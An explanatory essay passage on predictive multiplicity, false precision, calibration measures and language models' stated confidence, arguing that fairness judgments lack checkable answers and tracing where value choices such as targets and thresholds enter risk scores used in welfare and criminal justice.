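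### Equally accurate models, different scores

Statisticians use the term predictive multiplicity when models that perform about equally well overall make different predictions for the same person. In an invented example, a benefits office has records of 400 claimants it has investigated, including whether each sent in forms late and whether each had recently moved. Model A uses only the late forms, and Model B uses only the moves.

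| Claimant's record | Past cases | Recorded as fraud | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late forms and a recent move | 100 | 60 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Late forms only | 100 | 30 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Recent move only | 100 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Neither | 100 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Model A gives a score of 0.45 to everyone with late forms because investigators recorded fraud for 90 of those 200 people. Model B gives 0.45 to everyone who moved recently because investigators also recorded fraud for 90 of those 200. Both models are calibrated on these records. With a threshold of 0.40, each would flag 200 people for investigation, 90 of them with recorded fraud. But a claimant who sent her forms late and has not moved recently would get a visit under Model A but not under Model B.

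In this example, the office can do better by checking the outcomes of the people the models disagree about. Among claimants with late forms only, the recorded rate was 30%, so 0.45 was too high and 0.20 too low. A model that used both facts would give them 0.30. Roth and Tolbert generalise this point. When two models differ substantially about many people, those people form a reference class of their own, and their outcomes will show that at least one model is wrong. Two models that disagree widely across a population therefore can never be equally well justified. This is a good reply to the fear that large-scale prediction must be arbitrary, provided that the institution builds a second model and compares the two. It does not help Alfred, because the method needs a sizeable group of people with known outcomes.

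*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) measured the disagreement for RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate how likely prisoners are to reoffend. RisCanvi's risk levels inform parole decisions. Singh and Castillo assembled records of 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019 and built simple points-based models to predict whether a person would return to prison under a new sentence within five years. They trained the models on the earlier releases and tested them on 1,881 people who left prison in 2019.

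Their search produced 78 models with similar error rates, both overall and across demographic groups. On average, a pair of these models made the same yes-or-no prediction for 91% of people. All 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70% of people. For the other 30% or so, the prediction depended on which model the prison used. Most of these people were close to the cut-off.

Singh and Castillo find this fairly reassuring. The models gave quite different weights to the same facts, but their results still mostly agreed, far more than they had to in theory. Earlier researchers often found more disagreement, including on data from the US court tool COMPAS. But 30% is a large share when parole may be at stake, and it is a minimum for these prisoners, because adding equally good models to the 78 could raise it but not lower it.

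Singh and Castillo could not tell from the evidence which model was right for the contested prisoners, so they proposed a rule based on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. Each prisoner would get the lowest score that any of the 78 models gave them. Compared with their basic points-based models, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly predicted to reoffend from about 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders wrongly predicted not to reoffend from 17% to 31%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for reoffenders and non-reoffenders, stayed at about 70%. Someone who cared more about public safety could reasonably object to the rule, and Singh and Castillo acknowledge the trade-off.

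Better models may reduce the problem. In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that models with greater capacity conflicted less about individual patients because they were more accurate. Where conflict remains, an institution could disclose it. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes using the amount of disagreement about a person to measure how reliable any prediction for that person is. A caseworker would then learn that comparable models gave this claimant scores ranging from 0.20 to 0.45. Even a single language model can produce such a spread, for example by scoring the same résumé differently on different runs.

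### Do people trust precise numbers more?

False precision does more harm if readers take exactness as a sign of knowledge, and several experiments suggest that they do. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer showed people exact answers to questions, such as 2,611 miles, and round ones, such as 2,600 miles. Participants thought the people who gave exact answers were more confident, according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*. In a second experiment, 163 participants guessed prices with the help of suggestions such as $60 or $63, then chose whose advice to take in later rounds. They clearly preferred the more precise advisers, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*.

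People can sensibly treat precision in each other's estimates as a sign of accuracy. Welsh, Navarro and Begg analysed estimates that people made under uncertainty and found that more precise estimates tended to be more accurate and to come from more confident people. Someone who says 2,611 has usually looked it up. Precision is not such a sign in software output. The number of decimal places on a caseworker's screen depends on how a programmer formatted the output, so a model trained on 100 cases can display as many digits as one trained on a million.

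Readers may partly discount false precision when a number comes from a computer. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, told participants that a DVD player sold for either $29.75 or $30 and asked for an estimate related to the price. Participants who saw the precise price gave estimates closer to it, but only when the price seemed to come from a human being, such as the retailer, and not from a computer. If this carries over to risk scores, decimals from a statistical tool might impress people less than decimals from an expert witness. People might respond to a chatbot that answers in ordinary sentences as they would to either a human or a computer.

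Later results are more mixed. Thorsteinson (2021), in *Knowledge of precise offers as a negotiating tactic*, asked people to imagine a job offer with a salary of $40,000 or $39,982. In the first of three studies, with 292 participants, those who saw the round figure would have asked for $46,416 on average, compared with $43,800 for those who saw the precise one. This is the usual effect of a precise offer, and telling people that the precise figure might be a tactic made no significant difference to the amount. Ratings of competence did not account for the effect in this study, contrary to the usual explanation that people see whoever makes a precise offer as more competent. People who saw the precise figure were also more likely to say they would negotiate at all.

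*From Delays to Densities* (2024) tested how precision affects trust in forecasts presented as speech, text or charts. Precision had no significant effect on trust in the spoken forecasts or the charts, but among the text forecasts, people trusted the most concrete version most. Neither this experiment nor Thorsteinson's directly repeats the adviser experiments, so they limit the finding without overturning it.

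The effect of precision also depends on expertise. *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision in Price Decisions* summarises earlier research showing that very precise prices influence amateurs more than less precise ones do, but can backfire with experts. It gives the example of estate agents and a house listed at €978,781.63. A judge who has seen thousands of scores might be similarly sceptical, or might respond like an amateur, knowing a great deal about crime but little about statistics. The experiments give some support to the premise that numerical form makes scores look more exact than they are, but participants mostly judged prices, salaries and forecasts, and the experiments did not test judges or caseworkers with risk scores.

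Rounding is an easy remedy for false precision about facts. People usually take multiples of five as approximate and a figure like 52 as exact, according to research reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025). Data users interviewed for *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025) likewise felt that readers immediately recognize a rounded number as imprecise. A benefits office with only 100 comparable cases could report "roughly 30 to 45%" instead of 0.37. Rounding would not help the homelessness agency, whose nine and seven points are already whole numbers. Its caseworkers would learn more from seeing that the two households swap places when an illness counts for eight months instead of five.

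## Calibration, and why it does not reach questions of value

A benefits office that rounds 0.37 to "30 to 45%" still needs to know whether its figures are right. To find out, it can compare its probabilities with what happened to many claimants. The two match, and the scores are calibrated, if for every value s that the model gives,

P(Y = 1 | score = s) = s.

If 1,000 claimants have a score of 0.3 and investigators later record fraud for about 300 of them, the model is calibrated at that score. The count need not be exactly 300, because even if each claimant really had a 30% risk, chance would usually put the total between about 272 and 328. A count of 450 would mean that the score understates the risk by 15 percentage points.

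### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this comparison to a model that gives many different scores. An analyst sorts the cases into bins by score, such as 0.3 to 0.4, and finds the gap between the average score and the observed rate in each bin. ECE is the average gap, with larger bins counting for more. If n_b of the N cases fall in bin b,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in b − observed rate in b|.

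If investigators record fraud for 300 of the 1,000 claimants, the ECE is 0. If they record it for 450, it is 0.15.

The Brier score works case by case. It is the average squared difference between each probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)².

A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. If a model gives all 1,000 claimants a score of 0.3 and 300 of them are frauds, each fraud adds (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 to the total and each honest claim adds 0.3² = 0.09. The Brier score is the average, (300 × 0.49 + 700 × 0.09) / 1,000 = 0.21.

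The Brier score gives a forecaster no reason to exaggerate. If the true probability is q, a forecaster who states p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. Expected calibration error (ECE) lacks this property, and its value depends on how the analyst groups scores into bins. If half the scores in a bin are five points too high and the other half five points too low, the errors cancel and the bin appears perfectly calibrated.

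Calibration alone does not make a score useful. Suppose the office has only these 1,000 claimants, so the base rate, or overall rate of fraud, is 30%. The table compares three ways of scoring them. Its last column, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen claimant who committed fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen claimant who did not, with ties counting as half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

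| Scores for the same 1,000 claimants | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for everyone | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 for 500 people, 50 of whom committed fraud, and 0.5 for the other 500, 250 of whom did | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 for the 300 who committed fraud and 0.8 for the 700 who did not | 0.59 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

If everyone's score is the base rate, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but investigators can't use them to decide whom to visit. Scores of 0.8 for honest claimants and 0.9 for everyone else separate the two groups perfectly, but an office that investigates everyone above 0.5 would visit all 700 honest claimants.

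Something close to the base-rate case happens in practice. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, had language models rate texts for 14 qualities, such as politeness, and give a confidence figure for each rating. A rating counted as correct if it was close enough to the human one. Standard statistical corrections often cut the ECE from above 0.4 to below 0.03, but most did so by pushing every confidence figure towards the overall success rate. A supplier who advertises a low ECE may therefore be selling scores that barely distinguish one case from another.

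### How well language models state their confidence

A language model can write out a probability that its answer is correct, which researchers call verbalized confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some needed careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts a model could hardly have learned, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

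Someone who guesses at random and honestly reports 25% confidence can expect a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, about as bad as a model that always claimed certainty and was wrong 37% of the time. The benchmark is small and has only one human participant, but the choice of questions is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between models.

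Calibration depends as much on the difficulty of the question as on the choice of model. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 somewhat older models on six sets of questions. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be. In one set, the models predicted a person's age at death from sex and current age, then gave the probability that their guess was right within a given number of years. The true probability was calculated from official life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%.

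Results on newer models are mixed. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models 41 financial questions to answer from a folder of documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in every answer and averaged 98.5%, but it was right 83% of the time. When Claude Fable 5 reported at least 90%, its average confidence and its accuracy were both about 95%. After Sánchez added irrelevant documents, Fable 5's accuracy on such answers fell to 89%, while its average confidence was 93.5%. The automatic marking sometimes marked correct answers wrong because of their wording, so the true gaps may be smaller.

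The gap was much larger on much harder questions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open geometry problems that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to give a probability for each. On the 87 problems that were well posed and still open, the average probability was 61.7%. The model solved nine, or 10.3%, which is impressive in itself. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every problem a probability of 50%. The probabilities still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714, and the 17 problems with the highest probabilities included four of the nine it solved. A mathematician could sensibly use the model's probabilities to decide which problem to try first, but not to estimate the chance of success.

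On easy factual questions, a model's stated confidence can roughly match how often it is right. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave 99 trivia questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and a DeepSeek model. Both models had an ECE below 0.05 and an AUROC above 0.93. But when they reworded the request for confidence without changing its meaning, the scores for between 4% and 9% of the same answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. An institution that acts only above such a threshold would treat those cases differently depending on how someone phrased the request.

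A model's stated confidence can also be uninformative. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six frontier models attributing texts to authors of different ages, found that for five of the models, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. A chatbot's "90% confident" may therefore be informative on trivia but not on a judgement about a person, so an office has to test it on its own kind of case.

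### Why models overstate their confidence

One proposed cause of overconfidence is how developers train models. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model earns the same reward for a correct answer whatever confidence it states, so nothing discourages it from overstating its confidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites research by Xie and colleagues finding that training a model to reproduce example answers tends to keep it calibrated, whereas optimising it for rewards tends to make it overconfident.

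An obvious remedy is to put confidence into the reward. If z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, the reward can be

z − (c − z)².

Reinforcement learning can penalize a wrong answer by the square of the model's stated confidence, so the penalty is 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.04 at 20%. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained a small model this way. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell, but its confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. They attribute this to the confidence levels that models give before this training. Three small models they examined gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and reinforcement learning can only reward figures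 that a model produces.

To solve this, they first train the model on a wider range of figures. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own correctness (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 are correct, a correct response gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one gets 0.2. Adding this step improved calibration and ranking for all five reinforcement-learning methods they tried, across 16 benchmarks.

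Another explanation is that models contain useful information about their accuracy but don't use it when they state a confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) examined the internal activity of three small open models. A simple statistical test on that activity predicted how often a model would answer a question correctly. The pattern of activity associated with high stated confidence was almost unrelated to the pattern associated with accuracy. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the accuracy estimated from internal activity improved calibration four- to sevenfold. Nobody has shown that the largest commercial models work the same way.

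More computation can help too. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at its low reasoning setting to 0.117 at its standard one, although the high setting did no better. Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models on the life-expectancy questions, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150.

*Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) describes a 1992 analysis by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that experts tend to be well calibrated only if they get consistent, detailed feedback on their errors. Training a model to state its confidence also depends on feedback, so somebody has to be able to mark its answers right or wrong.

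### A question with no outcome to check

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that calibration measures need only a confidence score and a judgment of whether the answer is correct for each example. Those judgments are merely tedious to collect for most factual questions, but when a question of value is contested, people disagree about which answer is correct.

Suppose a claimant reports a new job six weeks late, and the benefits office stops a month's payment as a penalty. A caseworker asks a chatbot whether the penalty is fair and gets the answer "yes, 80% confident". To test that figure, the office could collect 1,000 penalties that the chatbot called fair with 80% confidence and see whether about 800 were fair, but someone would first have to decide which penalties were fair.

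The office does have records it could use, such as whether the claimant appealed, whether a tribunal upheld the penalty, or whether the claimant reported changes on time afterwards. A model could be well calibrated on any of these. But a claimant may be too exhausted to appeal, a tribunal may have to uphold a lawful penalty that it considers harsh, and an unfair penalty may be an effective deterrent. Each record measures fairness only for someone who already accepts a particular view of what makes a penalty fair.

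Suppose two officials, Maya and Tom, review the 1,000 files. Maya counts a penalty as fair if it is no larger than the overpayment, while Tom counts it as fair only if the claimant knew she had to report the job. Maya marks 800 penalties as fair and Tom marks 450. The chatbot's ECE is 0 against Maya's answers and 0.35 against Tom's. They may agree on every fact in every file, including the size of each overpayment and what each claimant knew, so the office could not find out which ECE is the real one by investigating further. A low ECE on this question shows that the chatbot agrees with whoever marked the answers.

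A calibration test needs a correct answer for each case, but any answer to "is this penalty fair?" depends on a view of fairness. If informed people disagree about which view is right, they will also disagree about the answers, and therefore about whether the model is calibrated. The same applies to a caseworker who says she is "80% sure" that a penalty is fair.

The argument does not apply to every question that contains a moral word. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) points out that in many areas of life, experts and the public largely agree on acceptable behaviour. Almost everybody would call it unfair to penalise a claimant for a clerk's typing error, so an office could include such cases in a test without much controversy. The argument also does not apply to the facts behind a penalty, such as whether the claimant received the office's letter. A model's estimate of that probability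 can be well or badly calibrated in the ordinary way.

An office could also define a fair penalty as one that follows its published guidelines, just as an employer could define "suitable" as staying two years in the job. Caseworkers could then check the chatbot's 80% figure, but Tom might accept it and still think the guidelines are unfair.

### Can public opinion supply the answers?

If nobody can observe fairness directly, researchers could use a majority vote to label decisions as fair or unfair, as they already do to label texts as offensive or polite. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed that measuring calibration against a majority vote is unsound even when researchers only want to know what people think.

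Suppose 60 out of every 100 people call each of a set of penalties fair. A model that predicts opinion perfectly would give "fair" a probability of 0.60. If the majority's answer is treated as correct, "fair" is always the right answer, so the model is right 100% of the time with an average confidence of 60%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.40. It could reach zero error only by giving "fair" a probability of 1.0, which would hide the disagreement of the other 40%.

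Baan and colleagues demonstrated the problem with roughly 1,500 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The data set's makers had chosen pairs on which earlier readers disagreed. A hypothetical model that reproduced the exact share of votes for every label had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a real language model from 2019, had an ECE of 0.14, so by the standard measure it was better calibrated than the model that matched people's votes exactly.

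Even a correctly counted majority vote would not show what is fair. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, discuss the Moral Machine experiment, an online game that recorded whom players said they would prefer a self-driving car to spare in an unavoidable crash. Using these answers to mark a car's decisions as morally correct assumes that whatever most players prefer is right, which the answers cannot establish.

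Some philosophers deny that there are moral facts beyond human attitudes, and they can reply that public opinion is then the best available target. LaCroix accepts this in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), but objects that researchers often present findings about opinion as if they were findings about ethics. His objection also holds for a benefits office. It may be useful to know that most people would accept a penalty, and the office misleads nobody if it reports this as a finding about opinion.

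Predicting the whole spread of opinion is better than predicting the majority. Baan and colleagues propose measuring the distance between the model's probabilities and the actual shares of people who chose each answer:

distance = ½ Σ |model's probability for an answer − share of people who chose it|.

If the model gives "fair" 0.70 and "unfair" 0.30, and people split 60 to 40, the distance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10. A model that predicts the split exactly now scores 0, the best possible result. The measure also shows when ECE exaggerates an improvement. A standard correction reduced RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03 but its average distance from human opinion only from 0.26 to 0.22.

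*Crowd-Calibrator* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) estimates how a crowd would divide over a text, and leaves the text unlabelled if the model's probabilities are far from that estimate. It did about as well as existing methods on hate speech and better on pairs of sentences like those that Baan and colleagues used. For subjects on which people disagree, this is an improvement over forcing a single label on every text. However, it needs a lot of data, such as about 100 judgments on each of a set of texts, or a few people who have each judged more than 2,000 texts.

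A survey can measure the spread of opinion, so a model can be calibrated to it. But the office has to choose whom to survey. If 60% of taxpayers and 25% of claimants call a penalty fair, both figures can be accurate, and choosing between them means deciding whose view should count. A 60% share of opinion is also not a 60% probability that the penalty is fair. If a campaign persuaded another 20% of taxpayers without telling them anything new about the case, the share would rise to 80%, but nobody would have a better reason to think the penalty fair.

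Developers sometimes ask one model the same question many times and use how often the answers agree as a measure of its confidence. This fails when more than one answer is acceptable. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that models alternate between correct answers and so appear unsure, as they do when they make mistakes. A hiring model that picks Amira in half its runs and Ben in the other half may lack information about them, or there may be no fact about which of them is better.

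### Can experts supply them?

In many fields, researchers use expert verdicts as the correct answers. Radiologists label scans, for example, and a biopsy can later show whether they were right. *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority* describes ordinary technical authority as trust in experts' statements, based on the assumption that someone can check them independently against evidence. No comparable test can show whether a judgment about fairness is right.

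Agreement among experts might partly make up for this, but moral philosophers disagree about basic principles. LaCroix and Luccioni illustrate the disagreement with two well-known thought experiments. In one, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a person off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Some utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, would act in both cases. Followers of Kant would refuse to push anyone, because that uses a person merely as a means. Any answer key for the footbridge case would therefore count one school of experts as wrong.

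Choosing the experts raises the problem again. The philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that the conditions for counting as a moral expert depend on moral theory. If a utilitarian and a Kantian each chose a panel of people with good moral judgment, they might well choose different people. The office would therefore have to favor a moral theory before the panel considered any penalties.

Experts can still assess how someone reasons. *MoReBench* (2025) tests language models' reasoning about morally ambiguous situations using criteria written by 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, rather than a single correct verdict for each situation. An expert could mark down an answer that never considered whether the claimant knew the rule, even if the expert had no settled view on the penalty. Such criteria are useful for testing a chatbot's advice, but they cannot show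 whether a stated confidence of 80% should have been 60%.

### What if value questions have true answers?

Moral realists believe some moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* explains. If they are right, the penalty is either fair or not, and at least one of Maya and Tom is wrong whenever they disagree about a file. The chatbot's confidence would then be well or badly calibrated whether or not anybody could tell. Realists can add that many factual questions also have true answers that nobody can find out, such as whether a suspect committed a crime a century ago when all the evidence has gone.

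This reply works against anyone who infers from disagreement that value questions have no true answers, but the argument about calibration doesn't depend on that inference. To test a model, people need answers that they can identify and agree to use, and they could lack such answers even if there is a moral truth. LaCroix and Luccioni note that anyone who builds a moral benchmark assumes both that moral facts exist and that we have access to them. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord observes in *Epistemology Moral* (2014) that people's confidence in their moral views doesn't explain how they could know them, especially when others are equally confident of the opposite. If Maya and Tom were both realists, each would take their own answers to be the true ones.

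LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that benchmarks would fail even if realism were true, because no test can cover all the rare situations a system will meet. The same reasoning would dismiss tests of medical diagnosis, which also miss rare cases, yet doctors still learn something from testing a diagnostic model on common diseases.

A more promising option for realists is to test models on moral questions that almost everyone answers alike, then trust their confidence on the disputed ones. A model that did badly on the easy questions would deserve less trust, but doing well on them would not show which side to believe on the disputed ones. Maya and Tom would both condemn penalizing a claimant for a clerk's typing error when she owed nothing. Their rules give different answers only in cases such as that of someone who was substantially overpaid but never knew she had to report her job. Michael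 and colleagues found that even for factual questions, good calibration on easy ones is a poor guide to calibration on hard ones, though researchers can discover this by checking the hard answers too.

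## Where value judgments enter a score

A fraud score, unlike a verdict on fairness, can pass an ordinary calibration test. But people still have to make value judgments at six or more points in producing and using the score.

| Point of entry | What someone has to choose | Who usually chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Target variable | Which recorded outcome stands in for what the institution cares about | The developer, from whatever records exist |
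| Inputs | Which facts about a person may count | The developer, and the staff who fill in the answers |
| Error weights | How much worse one kind of mistake is than the other during training | The developer, often by leaving the two equal |
| Fairness measure | Which figure should be the same for different groups | The developer, rarely with an explanation |
| Bands | Which probabilities to call low, medium or high risk | The developer or the institution |
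| Threshold | The score at which to act | The institution, sometimes under political pressure |

Developers, many of them private companies, make most of these choices. Mulligan and Bamberger write in *Procurement as Policy* that because government agencies acquire such systems through procurement, they and the public have little say in the design and may know little about it. Wang and colleagues, who compared eight prominent tools in *Against Predictive Optimization*, add that agencies often don't notice they are handing policy-making to the supplier.

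### From the target to the cut-off

A target can leave out much of what an institution wants. In hiring, Wang and colleagues note, a developer might use sales figures as the target for sales staff, a year's retention for flight attendants and client ratings for tutors. A company that hires on predicted sales gives no credit for helping colleagues. Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* that the target is the main source of racial disparity in criminal justice predictions. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, an accurate model of arrests will predict more arrests for them in future. She objects to predicting "any arrest" just because the data are easy to get, when the risk that matters is serious crime.

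Leaving out an input such as race does not solve this problem. Mayson argues that if the target is more common in one group, limiting the inputs cannot remove the disparity without making the tool less accurate. Developers may still have reasons to exclude a fact. Durham Constabulary in England built its Harm Assessment Risk Tool with the University of Cambridge, and the police later changed it over concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods, as Narayanan (2025) notes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*

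Frontline staff make further judgments when they fill in the answers. *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (Green, 2020) describes a study of criminal justice staff who played down risk factors for people from minorities accused of minor offences, to give them low scores. They also interpreted information about sexual and violent offenders in ways that produced high scores. In 2016 a New York prisoner who had committed no infractions in the previous decade lost a bid for parole because a rehabilitation coordinator answered "yes" to a question about notable disciplinary issues.

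Training a model means searching for one that makes few mistakes, so the developer has to decide how much each kind counts. Many developers count them equally. In *Machine learning and the myth of neutral decision making*, Manley (2020) regards this as a policy choice like any other. The Durham developers explicitly gave more weight to releasing someone who then commits violence than to holding someone who would not have reoffended, and their tool makes the second mistake about twice as often as the first.

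A developer who wants a model to treat groups fairly also has to decide what should be equal between them. For a model that predicts reoffending, it could be the share of people the model flags, the share of flagged people who reoffend, or the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags. Champion, in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, notes that such measures draw attention to the several competing goals a model may have. According to Wang and colleagues, most developers claim their tools are fair but seldom say what they mean by it. Mayson finds no useful guidance in American law on which measure to put first.

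Users often see a band instead of a probability. Green reports that no prominent risk tool in American criminal justice shows judges the probability. COMPAS divides a population into ten equal groups and scores them from 1 to 10. A score of 10 means that someone is rated riskier than about 90% of that population, whether their chance of rearrest is high or low. The rearrest rate in a tool's highest band can be as low as 3.8%, and officials often do not know what probability a band represents.

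The institution then decides which scores or bands call for action, and it can later revise that decision. After police rearrested several defendants whom New Jersey courts had released on gun charges, the attorney general's office pressed the courts to alter the state's risk tool to recommend detention for everyone arrested on the same charges, whatever their predicted risk. Under that change, the recommendation for a defendant could switch from release to detention with no change in estimated risk.

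### The threshold rule

If an institution can say how bad each mistake is, it can calculate its threshold. Let p be the calibrated probability that a claimant has committed fraud. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, which here means investigating an honest claimant, and C_FN the cost of a false negative, which means leaving a fraudulent one alone. Correct decisions count as costing nothing. Investigating then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving the claimant alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The office should investigate when

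p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP.

Adding p × C_FP to both sides and dividing by C_FP + C_FN gives

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If missing a fraud and investigating needlessly are equally bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and the office does not investigate a claimant with p = 0.35. If missing a fraud is four times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and the office investigates her. Two officials could agree on every fact about her, including the probability, and still disagree about whether to investigate.

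By the same rule, anyone who acts at a threshold t treats a missed case as (1 − t)/t times as bad as a needless intervention. Suppose a court detains everyone in a band with a rearrest rate of 3.8%. That makes sense only if releasing someone who is later rearrested is at least 25 times as bad as detaining someone who would not have been rearrested. A judge who sees only the words "high risk" cannot tell that she is accepting this ratio.

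*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates of the ratio for reoffending tools that range from 2.6 to more than 15. A ratio of 2.6 gives a threshold of 28%, and a ratio of 15 gives about 6%. A defendant with a 15% chance of reoffending would be released at the first threshold and jailed at the second.

The calculation requires putting a home visit and a lost sum of public money on one scale, which some people will refuse to do. It also assumes that acting on a true case prevents the harm. And where a shortage of investigators fixes the threshold, the council's decision about how many to pay for largely replaces the cost ratio in setting it.

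Costs can also enter twice. Suppose a developer makes each missed fraud count four times as much during training and does not correct the scores afterwards. In the ideal case, a claimant whose real probability is p gets a score of

4p / (4p + 1 − p).

Someone with a real probability of 0.35 would score 0.68. If the office doesn't know this and applies its own threshold of 0.2, it will investigate everyone whose real probability is above about 6%. It would then be treating a missed fraud as 16 times as bad as a needless visit, although both the developer and the office thought it was four times as bad. Unequal penalties are standard practice in training models for high-stakes decisions, and *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) shows for two applications that this can backfire. An office can avoid the double counting by asking the developer for plain calibrated probabilities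 and setting the threshold according to how bad it considers each kind of error.

### Can a model leave the values to its users?

Philosophers of science argued over the same division of labour in the 1950s. They disagreed about what philosophers now call inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists make value judgments as part of scientific work itself. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. That depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

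Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgments and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor wants to use the vaccine on children and a vet wants to use it on pet monkeys. The same probability may be high enough for the monkeys and too low for the children. If so, a scientist who declares the batch safe gives the doctor the wrong answer, and one who applies the stricter standard and declares it unsafe gives the vet the wrong answer. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist give both of them the probability, so that each could weigh the consequences of their own decision.

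Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. It has some force against a fraud score of 0.37 based on 100 past cases, because somebody decided that 100 cases were enough to show a caseworker a figure. The office could also show the 95% interval of 28% to 47%, which would help, but somebody would still have chosen a 95% interval over a 99% one.

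Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives two further answers. First, people act on what scientists tell them, so scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable results of their mistakes. Second, and more important for AI scores, scientists run inductive risks long before they have a probability to report.

Her main example is a 1978 study of whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver on at least three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. On the third occasion, in 1990, seven experts could not agree and took majority votes. Treating borderline growths as harmless makes dioxins look safer, which risks weak regulation and harm to the public, while treating them as cancerous risks imposing needless costs on industry. Scientists often guard against such leanings by hiding which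 animals received which dose, but the pathologists could recognise the higher-dose slides by other liver damage. The 1990 count led the state of Maine to relax its rules.

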